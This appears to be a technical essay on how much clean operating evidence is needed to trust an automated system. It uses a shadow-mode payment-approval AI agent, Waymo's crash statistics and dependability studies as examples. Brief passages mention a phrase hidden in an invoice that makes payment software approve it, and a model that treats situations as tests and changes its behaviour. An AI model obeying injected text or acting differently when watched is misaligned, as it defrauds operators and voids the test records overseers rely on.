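Taneja and Weber raise a different objection, about agents that are allowed to act alone after a series of human approvals. Their own system counts consecutive approved actions and resets to zero when a reviewer rejects one, so it counts only actions a person has already accepted. If the reviewer was stopping the bad actions, the clean record is evidence about the reviewer. The record gives an upper bound on the failure rate with review, but the operator needs to know the rate without review. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work that out from the approval record alone.

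Suppose the payment software would release 20 bad payments in a million decisions, and reviewers stop 19 of them. The record shows one failure in a million, which meets the company's target. When the reviewers leave, the company can expect about 15 losses a year instead of fewer than one.

A shadow run can avoid this, because the log can store the software's decision before anyone corrects it. The objection still applies if the log keeps only the corrected version, or if reviewers leave out mistakes they think the staff would have caught. It also applies if staff send suspicious invoices back before the software sees them, since nobody will do that after the handover. The company should therefore copy each request to the software as it arrives, before anyone screens it.

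## Correlated cases, changing systems and unrepresentative periods

The rule of three treats 3 million clean decisions as 3 million independent tests of the same software, under the conditions it will meet in live use. In a real four-year run, many requests resemble each other, the company keeps updating the software, and some dangerous conditions rarely occur. This makes the evidence weaker than 3 million independent tests would provide, even if reviewers recognise every failure.

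### Decisions that share a cause

Suppose each of the payment company's suppliers sends a monthly batch of 20 invoices. If the software judges one invoice in a batch correctly, it will probably judge the other 19 correctly too, because they share a layout, a bank account and a sender. Those 19 add less evidence than 19 invoices from different suppliers would.

Survey researchers measure this loss with the design effect. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* defines it as the variance of an estimate from a clustered sample, divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. It depends on the average cluster size $m$ and the correlation $\rho$ between outcomes in the same cluster:

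$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 2.9. Three million decisions provide as much evidence as about 1.03 million independent ones. The company therefore needs 8.7 million decisions to rule out a failure rate above its tolerable 1 in 1,000,000.

| Correlation within a batch of 20 | Design effect | Clean decisions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
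| 0 | 1 | 3.0 million | 4.1 years |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 million | 4.9 years |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 8.7 million | 11.9 years |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 31.5 million | 43 years |
| 1 | 20 | 60 million | 82 years |

In the last row, all 20 invoices in a batch succeed or fail together, so 3 million decisions amount to only 150,000 tests, one for each batch.

The design effect is only a rough guide when the record is clean, because it describes the spread of an estimate, and the usual confidence interval built on it has zero width when no failures are observed. The required run length depends instead on the average number of failures in a bad batch, meaning a batch with at least one failure. If that average is two, bad batches are half as common as failures, and the run has to be twice as long as it would for independent cases. For rare failures the average can't exceed the design effect, so the formula gives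 a long enough run if $\rho$ is right. In the example, where the design effect is 2.9, the beta-binomial distribution, a common model of clustered outcomes, gives an average of about 1.8 failures per bad batch.

A clean record contains no failures from which to estimate $\rho$. The company can check how its software's lesser mistakes, such as misread amounts, cluster by supplier, batch, invoice template and day. These mistakes are an imperfect guide to fraud, because a fraudster who finds a weakness will deliberately use it again. The company should therefore also calculate the worst case, in which each independent cluster counts as only one test. At 60,000 invoices a month in batches of 20, it has about 3,000 suppliers. If the software's success depends entirely on the supplier, four years of invoices are 3,000 tests, and a clean record shows only that the software misjudges fewer than about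 1 in 1,000 suppliers. More months of invoices from the same suppliers wouldn't improve that figure, but invoices from new ones would.

The software's memory can also link its decisions, because a failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, suggests treating everything between two resets as a single test. If the company clears the software's memory every night, a 1,500-day run counts as 1,500 tests.

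Ladkin is less strict about software that uses its memory only to summarise the past. His example is a controller that acts when a temperature rises too fast. One part calculates the rate of rise from past readings. The other receives only that rate and stores nothing, so an engineer can treat its responses as separate tests. The payment company could likewise treat a supplier's running total as another figure in the request, but it would still have to allow for similarities between requests from the same supplier.

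### When the company isn't sure about independence

A company may suspect that failures cluster without knowing how strongly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two unknowns: the failure rate $x$, and the chance $\lambda$ that another failure immediately follows a failure. Outcomes are independent if $\lambda = x$. The chance of $n$ clean decisions is

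$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1} \approx e^{-(1-\lambda)xn}$$

where the approximation holds for a small $x$ and a long run. The effective exposure is therefore about $(1-\lambda)n$. If half of all failures lead straight to another, the company needs 6 million clean decisions. If nine in ten do, it needs 30 million. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every decision has the same outcome as the first, and 3 million clean decisions are worth no more than one.

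With the conservative Bayesian inference in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the company only has to state how likely it thinks correlation is and how confident it is in the software before the run. It doesn't have to pick a value for $\lambda$.

Suppose the company starts out 75% sure that its software fails at most once in 10 million decisions. The table shows how sure the method allows the company to be, after a clean run, that the software meets the limit of 1 in 1 million.

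| Prior chance that failures cluster | After 3 million | After 10 million | After 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| 5% | 90% | 85% | 43% |
| 5%, but 75% sure that the software never fails | 93% | 94% | 94% |

A small doubt about independence makes little difference to the length of the run. With no such doubt, the company reaches 95% confidence after about 2.05 million clean decisions, and with a 1% doubt it needs about 2.44 million. With a 5% doubt, it never reaches 95%. If the doubt is 25%, as large as the company's doubt about the software itself, a clean record can't raise its confidence above the original 75%.

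Confidence can fall even while the record stays clean. Software that fails once in 10 million decisions should have failed about three times in 30 million, so a clean record of that length starts to look suspicious. The worst remaining explanation is that something makes all the outcomes the same, for example that the cases are too easy or that the reviewers can't recognise a failure. If the software might be perfect, that could also explain a long clean record, and confidence levels off.

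The loss can be far larger in other cases. In one example, the software passes 100,000 tests and the assessor doesn't believe it can be free of faults. If the test outcomes are independent, the 99% bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 21,000. Allowing a 0.35% chance of positive correlation raises the bound to 1 in 10. Suspecting negative correlation, in which failures are less likely to follow each other, barely changes the bound when the record is clean. A few isolated failures can make a long trial informative again, because they show that the outcomes don't all agree, but the company then needs many more clean decisions.

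These extreme results come from allowing $\lambda$ to equal 1, which is unrealistic for real payments but can describe a broken trial. Planted failures and a check on the mix of cases can distinguish a broken trial from excellent software, which a longer run can't do. If these checks rule out a broken trial, the company only has to deal with ordinary clustering, either by counting clusters or by extending the run. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* likewise recommends judging case by case whether the independence assumption is safe.

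### Evidence from earlier versions

Over four years the vendor will probably release new models, and the company will reword the software's instructions, connect new tools and adjust the score required to approve a payment. Any of these changes can create failures that the previous version didn't have.

If the vendor releases a new version every six months and the company restarts the count each time, no version makes more than about 365,000 decisions. A clean record then rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 120,000. The company could instead add up the decisions of all the versions, as the driverless-taxi company Waymo does with miles from successive software releases. But the total reflects only the average failure rate across versions. If eight versions contributed equally to 3 million clean decisions, the newest could fail eight times as often as the company tolerates and still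 have a 5% chance of a clean record.

After some changes, the old evidence still applies in full. If the company raises the score that the software requires before it approves a payment, and changes nothing else, the new version approves only payments that the old one would also have approved, so it can't add a severe failure. But if the company lowers the score, the new version also approves riskier payments that the old one would not have approved, and the old record contains no approvals of that kind.

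After other changes, the company can run the new version on the stored requests and compare its decisions with the old ones. Reviewers need to check only the payments that the new version approves and the old one refused. If there are 1,500 of these among 3 million requests and none would have been a failure, the new version has no failures in all 3 million. Replaying a tenth of the log is not enough, because a new version that approved nothing extra in 300,000 requests could still be adding failures at a rate of up to 1 in 100,000.

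A replay is a fair test only if the developers didn't use the same requests to build the new version. The company must also restore what the software's tools would have returned at the time, such as the contents of a supplier register. Once a new version of a multi-step agent acts differently from what was recorded, the replay can no longer show what would have happened next, which is also true of a shadow log.

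Without a replay, the company needs reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a conservative Bayesian method for using the old system's record in this case. In the worst case, the doubts about the two versions add together. If the company is 95% sure that the old version meets its limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, it can be only 85% sure that the new one meets the limit. After three such updates, it can be only 65% sure.

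The company can limit this by keeping a working copy of the original version and comparing each new version with it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that modify themselves, recommends a similar comparison with the starting system. After several changes, a direct comparison can give a much tighter bound than a chain of comparisons, because it includes one margin of error instead of one for every change.

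Evidence from old conditions can also be worth much less than its volume suggests. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an automated vehicle moving to new driving conditions, where difficult scenarios make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. The calculation puts 90% weight on the vehicle being at least as reliable as before. Even so, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions replace only about 120 in the new ones. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, adding the 1,000 old ones raises confidence from 84% to 90%, and further old evidence adds little.

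The company should restart the count if it can neither replay the log nor support the claim that the new version is no worse. This will often be necessary after putting a new model inside a multi-step agent or adding a tool that lets the software do something it couldn't do before. A developer's assurance that a change is harmless is not enough. Ladkin describes software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals and was sure there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

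To know when the system has changed, the company should log the version of the model, instructions, tools and thresholds with every decision. If the vendor hosts the model, the vendor could change it without notice, so the company should also run a fixed set of requests every day and investigate any unexpected change in the answers.

### Inputs that the run did not contain

Software that never changes can still become more dangerous if its inputs change. Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical, not just similar, to the distribution in the record.

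They illustrate this with software that has a maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on so that technicians can inspect the software's internal data, and the software routinely fails at its normal job while the mode is on. The developer's operating records usually leave out maintenance sessions. A customer's inputs may then match the records except that they occasionally include the special combination, and the software fails each time. If such a combination made up 1 in 10,000 of the payment company's requests, the failure rate would be at least a hundred times the tolerable rate.

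For payment software, the equivalent might be a phrase hidden in an invoice that makes the software approve it. A shadow run is unlikely to contain such a phrase, because fraudsters have no reason to look for one until the software can pay them. The company therefore can't guarantee that live inputs will match those in the shadow run, but it can compare the amounts, currencies, countries and new suppliers in the run with those it plans for live use, and treat anything missing from the run as untested. It can also pay specialists to attack the software before fraudsters do.

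Some AI models may also behave differently in a shadow run because they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's automated audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed the model treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic has published little about how the model's behaviour changes, so nobody can simply correct a shadow record for the effect.

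### Rare conditions and calendar time

Suppose the service that checks who owns a bank account is down for one day in 1,000, and the payment software has to decide without it. Those days account for 0.1% of decisions, or 3,000 in a run of 3 million. Even if none of those 3,000 decisions fails, the failure rate during an outage could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the company would lose an average of two large payments on each day the service is down.

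Even the 3,000 decisions would come from only one or two outages, so the company would have only one or two independent tests of how its software performs during an outage. A 1,500-day run would also have a 22% chance of including no outage.

The company can deal with this by setting a separate target for each condition, which statisticians call stratifying. It divides the one failure it tolerates per million decisions among the conditions, then divides each allowance by that condition's share of the decisions. Here the company allows half a failure on ordinary days and a quarter in each of the other conditions:

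| Condition | Share of decisions | Bound after 3 million clean decisions | Tolerable rate in this condition | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 89.9% | 1 in 899,000 | 1 in 1.8 million | 5.4 million |
| Month-end | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1.2 million |
| Account checks down | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 |

Accumulating these numbers naturally would take 12 million decisions, or about 16 years. The company would then know how much evidence it has for each condition and could recalculate the overall risk if outages became more common. Applying the same limit of 1 in 1,000,000 to outages as to other days would require 3 million outage decisions, or about 4,100 years.

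Higher volume can't replace calendar time, because a busy enough company could make 3 million decisions without reaching a month-end. The payment company's 1,500 days include 49 month-ends. If a fault in the closing routine would affect the whole month-end, the run tests for it only 49 times, and a clean record is still consistent with a failure chance of up to 6% at each month-end. The run also has a 66% chance of missing a market shock that happens once a decade on average. The plan should therefore specify how many month-ends, year-ends and outages the run must include, as well as how many decisions.

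The company can create some rare conditions itself. Because a shadow decision has no effect, the company can disconnect a copy of the software from the account-checking service while staff continue to use the service normally. At 2,000 requests a day, the company would collect the 12,000 decisions in six days. But this would test the software only on ordinary requests, and a fraudster who knew about a real outage might send more invoices and better forgeries. Until the software has been through enough real outages, the company can have its staff approve large payments whenever the service is down.

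## What the driving record shows about mileage arguments

Developers of driverless cars face the payment company's problem on a much larger scale. Fatal crashes are very rare per mile, and regulators would like evidence about them before the cars carry passengers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to provide that evidence. Waymo's cars have since driven almost the shortest distance they gave for deaths.

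### RAND's three questions

In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock used that rate as their benchmark and asked how many miles a fleet would need in order to:

- show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than the benchmark, if nobody dies during the test
- estimate its fatality rate to within 20%
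- show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the benchmark, with 80% power if the rate is really 20% lower.

The rule of three requires a fleet to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the benchmark. Estimating the fleet's death rate takes far more miles. After $x$ deaths, the margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or 96 deaths. At the benchmark rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. A version of the formula for beating the incumbent gives 11 billion miles to show a 20% improvement and 215 billion to show a 5% improvement.

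Injuries and crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
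| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The times assume 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour, or 21.9 million miles a year. No known fleet was that large. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". Driving seemed practical only for comparing crash rates, and even that might take years. They recommended adding simulation, tests of specific scenarios and pilot studies, and regulations that would change as evidence came in. They also warned that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

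### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. RAND's imaginary fleet would have needed over 12 years to drive that far. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) gives a total of 170 million miles for December 2025, so the fleet has since averaged about 17 million miles a month. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months, but 11 billion would take 56 years.

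Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which another vehicle, person or object touched one of its moving or temporarily stopped cars, whoever was at fault. Its published percentages imply these approximate counts:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
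|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals come from the exact Poisson distribution and treat the human figures as known. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes would be far below one in a billion.

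Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company running a system often has both the best data for judging it and an interest in the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, is therefore a useful check. It examined crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal road safety regulator, whereas human drivers often don't report a dented bumper to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

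The analysis retained 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Crashes with a known injury were 81% less frequent. In Austin the rates were almost equal, but Waymo's figure there came from only two crashes.

The study used Waymo's mileage and the same federal crash reports, and its 50 million miles are part of the 271 million, so it isn't a second independent trial. But it used different rules for choosing crashes and a different human benchmark, and it still found a large reduction. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers couldn't do the same for other companies because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

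### Why a large improvement shows sooner

Waymo's results are consistent with RAND's arithmetic. RAND calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to detect a 20% reduction in deaths, whereas Waymo has shown reductions of 80% or more in outcomes that are much more common.

RAND's formula relies on a normal approximation, which Kalra and Paddock say requires more than 30 expected failures. The formula gives only about 180 million miles to show an 80% reduction in deaths, but a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than the benchmark would have only 0.4 expected deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have 1.9 expected deaths, and would have none about 14% of the time, so even 180 million miles without a death would not give 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers.

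The exact Poisson plans give a more realistic answer. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths is five times better than required. In the payment company example, the shortest plan with more than 80% power for a system that much better than required allowed two failures. Applied to deaths, that plan takes about 580 million miles and has 87% power.

| Miles needed | 20% fewer | 80% fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 11 billion | 580 million |
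| Reported injuries | 161 million | 8.2 million |

Measuring injuries instead of deaths reduces the miles required by a factor of about 70, and testing for an 80% reduction instead of a 20% reduction lowers them by another factor of about 20. Together, these changes reduce the requirement from 11 billion miles to 8 million, which Waymo now drives in about two weeks.

RAND's fleet would have taken 26 years to drive the 580 million miles needed for deaths alone, while Waymo's cars would take under three years at their present pace. RAND's estimates in years are out of date, mostly because nobody had a fleet this large in 2016, but its estimates in miles still hold for small improvements.

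### The record on deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough to expect a statistically significant result. It includes fatal crashes in its category of serious crashes.

At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars in the five areas that the company's comparison covers. NBC Bay Area described a multi-car wreck in San Francisco in early 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian. A second vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). EVwire reports that a pedestrian also died in a crash with an empty Waymo in Dallas, which is outside the five areas.

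At RAND's national rate, 3.0 deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with that death rate would have two or fewer deaths over that distance 43% of the time, so on this comparison the record is very weak evidence of an improvement.

But RAND's rate counts people killed, while the other figures count vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo explains the difference with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A company that operates only one of the cars would record one crash in 100 miles, so the fair comparison is with the rate per driver. Comparing its record with the rate per crash would make the company look twice as dangerous as it is.

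Teoh and colleagues' data provide a suitable rate. In the urban areas they cover, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, the expected number for Waymo's mileage is 6.0, and a fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have two or fewer only 6% of the time. If there has been a third fatal crash, the chance of three or fewer is 15%. With this benchmark, the evidence favours Waymo but falls short of 95% confidence. The test that allows two fatal crashes also needs only about 286 million miles instead of 580 million, which is another reason to choose the benchmark before the test.

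At the same rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. They found none, but human drivers would also have none about a third of the time over that distance.

### Objections to the comparison

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating the average driver is a lower standard than driving as well as a competent person. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on existing roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found that injury claims were 90% less frequent for its cars than for recent human-driven models. This comparison accounts for the age of the vehicles but not for drunk drivers.

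Location matters too, because crowded streets have more crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers police-reported crashes across a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below theirs. Waymo's weighting is sensible, since a car that works in the city centre shouldn't be compared with suburban drivers, but the percentage depends on it.

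A large improvement can still be statistically significant when the benchmark is inaccurate. Waymo had three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. That estimate of 58 would have to be more than seven times too high before the difference stopped being significant. But a 20% improvement would disappear if the benchmark were 25% too high.

#### Unreported crashes

About a third of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

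Teoh and colleagues instead adjust the Waymo data, leaving out crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. Their judgements were subjective, and they excluded 308 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, which left 64. Waymo would have needed 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139, nearly half of those they left out.

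They also relied on descriptions written by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to determine from such descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. Separate data on the points of contact showed 26 crashes in which the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. The instructions were to consider only the geometry of the crash, yet the model's answers still tended to follow the company's account. The payment company should expect the same problem if reviewers judge its software from the software's own explanations.

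#### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt, but about half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty. Jang found that injuries occurred in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, counting only crashes that met a minimum severity. The injury rate was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between the first two rates.

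Waymo answers that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It adds that airbags deploy whether or not its car is empty, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by a similar amount. This is a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain the whole improvement, but empty cars still make the injury figures a less reliable guide to how well the software drives.

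#### Pooled software releases

The 271 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that it assesses each release separately before using it. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, but years of good driving by earlier versions could still hide a new fault.

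Waymo can check individual releases for serious injuries, but for deaths it has to combine data from multiple releases. Suppose the whole fleet uses a new release for one month and drives 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 3.6 serious crashes over that distance, so a month with none would be good evidence that the release is safer than they are in that respect. They would have only about 0.4 fatal crashes, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 69% chance of going the month without one.

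#### Crashes without contact

In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV trying to get past collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out such crashes because police statistics don't count vehicles that weren't hit. This keeps the crash counts for Waymo and human drivers consistent, but it also excludes one of the clearest cases in which the software caused harm, although the comparison would have left out this crash anyway because it covers only ordinary streets.

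### Less severe crashes as a proxy for deaths

Even if serious crashes have fallen by 95%, deaths may not have fallen by as much. Waymo gives reasons to expect a large reduction. Its cars don't speed, they have no human driver who could be drunk or distracted, and passengers have to wear seat belts. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

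Those simulations cover only crashes that people had. A driverless car might also cause fatal crashes that a human driver wouldn't, and no collection of human crashes would include them.

Waymo has also reduced some kinds of crashes more than others. Its injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, but its front-to-rear crashes are only 48% below it. A car can avoid running red lights and still be hit from behind while stopped. If deaths are concentrated in crashes that Waymo's cars can do little to prevent, deaths will fall less than injuries.

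The few deaths so far are a reason for caution about using serious crashes as a proxy for deaths. About one in ten human-driver crashes with a serious injury or worse is fatal, judging from Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes and IIHS's data on fatal ones. If police reports have confirmed the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe, two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal. The reduction estimated from fatal crashes alone is about two-thirds rather than 95%, and it is so uncertain that there may be no reduction at all. Three crashes are too few to establish that the proxy is wrong, but they also don't support applying the 95% to deaths.

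A severe failure can also come from behaviour that ordinary collisions never test. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but ended up on top of her. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise could have learned little from records of minor bumps about what its car would do with a person underneath it.

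Teoh and colleagues say that this crash was enough to shut down Cruise's driverless programme. They say the same of the death in 2018 that ended Uber's, when a test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian. So even if a test that allows two deaths is statistically sound, the public may not let a company continue it after one.

### What shadow-mode miles can count

All of Waymo's 271 million miles came from live driving, in which the software controlled the cars, other road users reacted to them, and people were hurt when something went wrong. Remote staff can also give the software advice on request, so the record reflects its performance with that help available.

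Waymo couldn't have collected this evidence before it released the cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues) describes 6.1 million automated miles in the Phoenix area up to September 2020, all but 65,000 of them with a trained operator behind the wheel. At Waymo's current benchmark for Phoenix, human drivers would have had about 0.6 serious crashes over that distance. The miles were therefore too few to show, before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public there in 2020, that the service would cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock were right that evidence on the worst outcomes would have to come after release.

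Supervised testing is partly live, in that the software drives but an operator takes over when a crash seems likely. Engineers then work out what would have happened without the takeover. VentureBeat's *Waymo’s driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months* explains that Waymo rates these hypothetical crashes by the object the car would have hit, the speed and angle of the impact, and the likelihood of injury.

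In shadow mode, a person drives throughout and the software only records what it would have done. If a developer ran its software this way in ordinary cars for 275 million miles, about three people would die at RAND's benchmark rate, all in crashes with a human at the wheel. If nobody died, the drivers would deserve the credit. The number of crashes in shadow miles is therefore not evidence about the software, and the developer can't count them as live miles.

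The log can still provide counts of other things:

- pedestrians, vehicles and signals that the software failed to detect
- moments when it would have entered a junction against a red light
- emergencies in which the driver braked and the software would have braked too late or not at all.

Each of these concerns a single decision that the software made before its choice could have changed the scene. Reviewers can judge many of them from the recording, and human-driven cars can collect them in places where the developer doesn't yet think it safe to operate. If reviewers would recognise half of the errors that would have killed someone, the developer needs 550 million miles in which they find no such error, instead of 275 million, to match RAND's benchmark.

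Shadow mode reveals much less about how other people respond to the car. Understanding AI examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes, reported between August 2025 and March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In a couple of these, the Waymo may have braked or stopped for no good reason. A shadow log would record the unnecessary decision to brake but no crash, because the human driver would have kept going.

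## Failure rates that no feasible trial can demonstrate

RAND's benchmark for driverless cars is equivalent to one death in about 3.7 million hours of driving at 25 miles an hour, and Waymo needed years of live service to approach the distance required to test it. Aviation's limit is about 270 times stricter, allowing each catastrophic failure condition only once in a billion flying hours. That limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

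The payment company would face a similar problem if a single loss could bankrupt it. Its limit would be about 1 failure in 35 million decisions, and by the rule of three, showing that it met this limit would take 105 million decisions without a failure, or 144 years.

### Waiting for one failure

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long engineers would have to test a flight computer that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a 10-hour mission. Such a computer runs for 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait:

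| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are average waits for a single failure, and one failure is too little data for a sound decision. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher failure rate takes 342 years of testing without a failure, even with 10,000 copies of the computer. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. They make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time.

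### Extrapolating from repairs

Developers who can't wait that long might try to predict the failure rate instead. As they find and remove bugs, the program fails less often, and a reliability growth model extends that trend into the future. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. For the program called A1, the data were:

| Bugs removed | Chance of failure per input |
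|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 6 | 0.077% |

They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures, which assumes that each repair divides the failure rate by about four. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 on a 10-hour mission, so it must fail no more than once in about 360 trillion inputs. On the fitted line, A1 reaches that rate after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would appear only once in 107 trillion inputs, and at ten inputs a second the developers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

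The method saves so little time because the last bug that developers have to remove causes failures extremely rarely. In A1, it causes them only about three times as often as the target allows, so waiting for one takes about a third as long as it would at the target rate.

The fitted line is also favorable to A1. It implies that three repairs cut the failure rate by a factor of 70, but the last three in the data cut it by a factor of only 3.4. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar slowdown in the improvement of a military command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, its developers had tested it for 6,380 seconds, and a growth model estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, they had tested it for 12 times as long, but the estimated mean time was only 3.6 times as long.

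### Multiplying the failure rates of redundant versions

Engineers can build a very reliable machine from less reliable parts by duplicating them. Butler and Finelli examine the same idea for software, where three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version has a probability $p$ of one in a million of failing on each execution. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about $3p^2$, or 3 in a trillion. At one execution a second, the system then has about a 1 in 93 million chance of failing in an hour. If the versions don't fail independently, that hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

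Engineers can't establish that versions fail independently without observing how often they fail together, and these joint failures are as rare as the system failures the engineers were trying to avoid testing for. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

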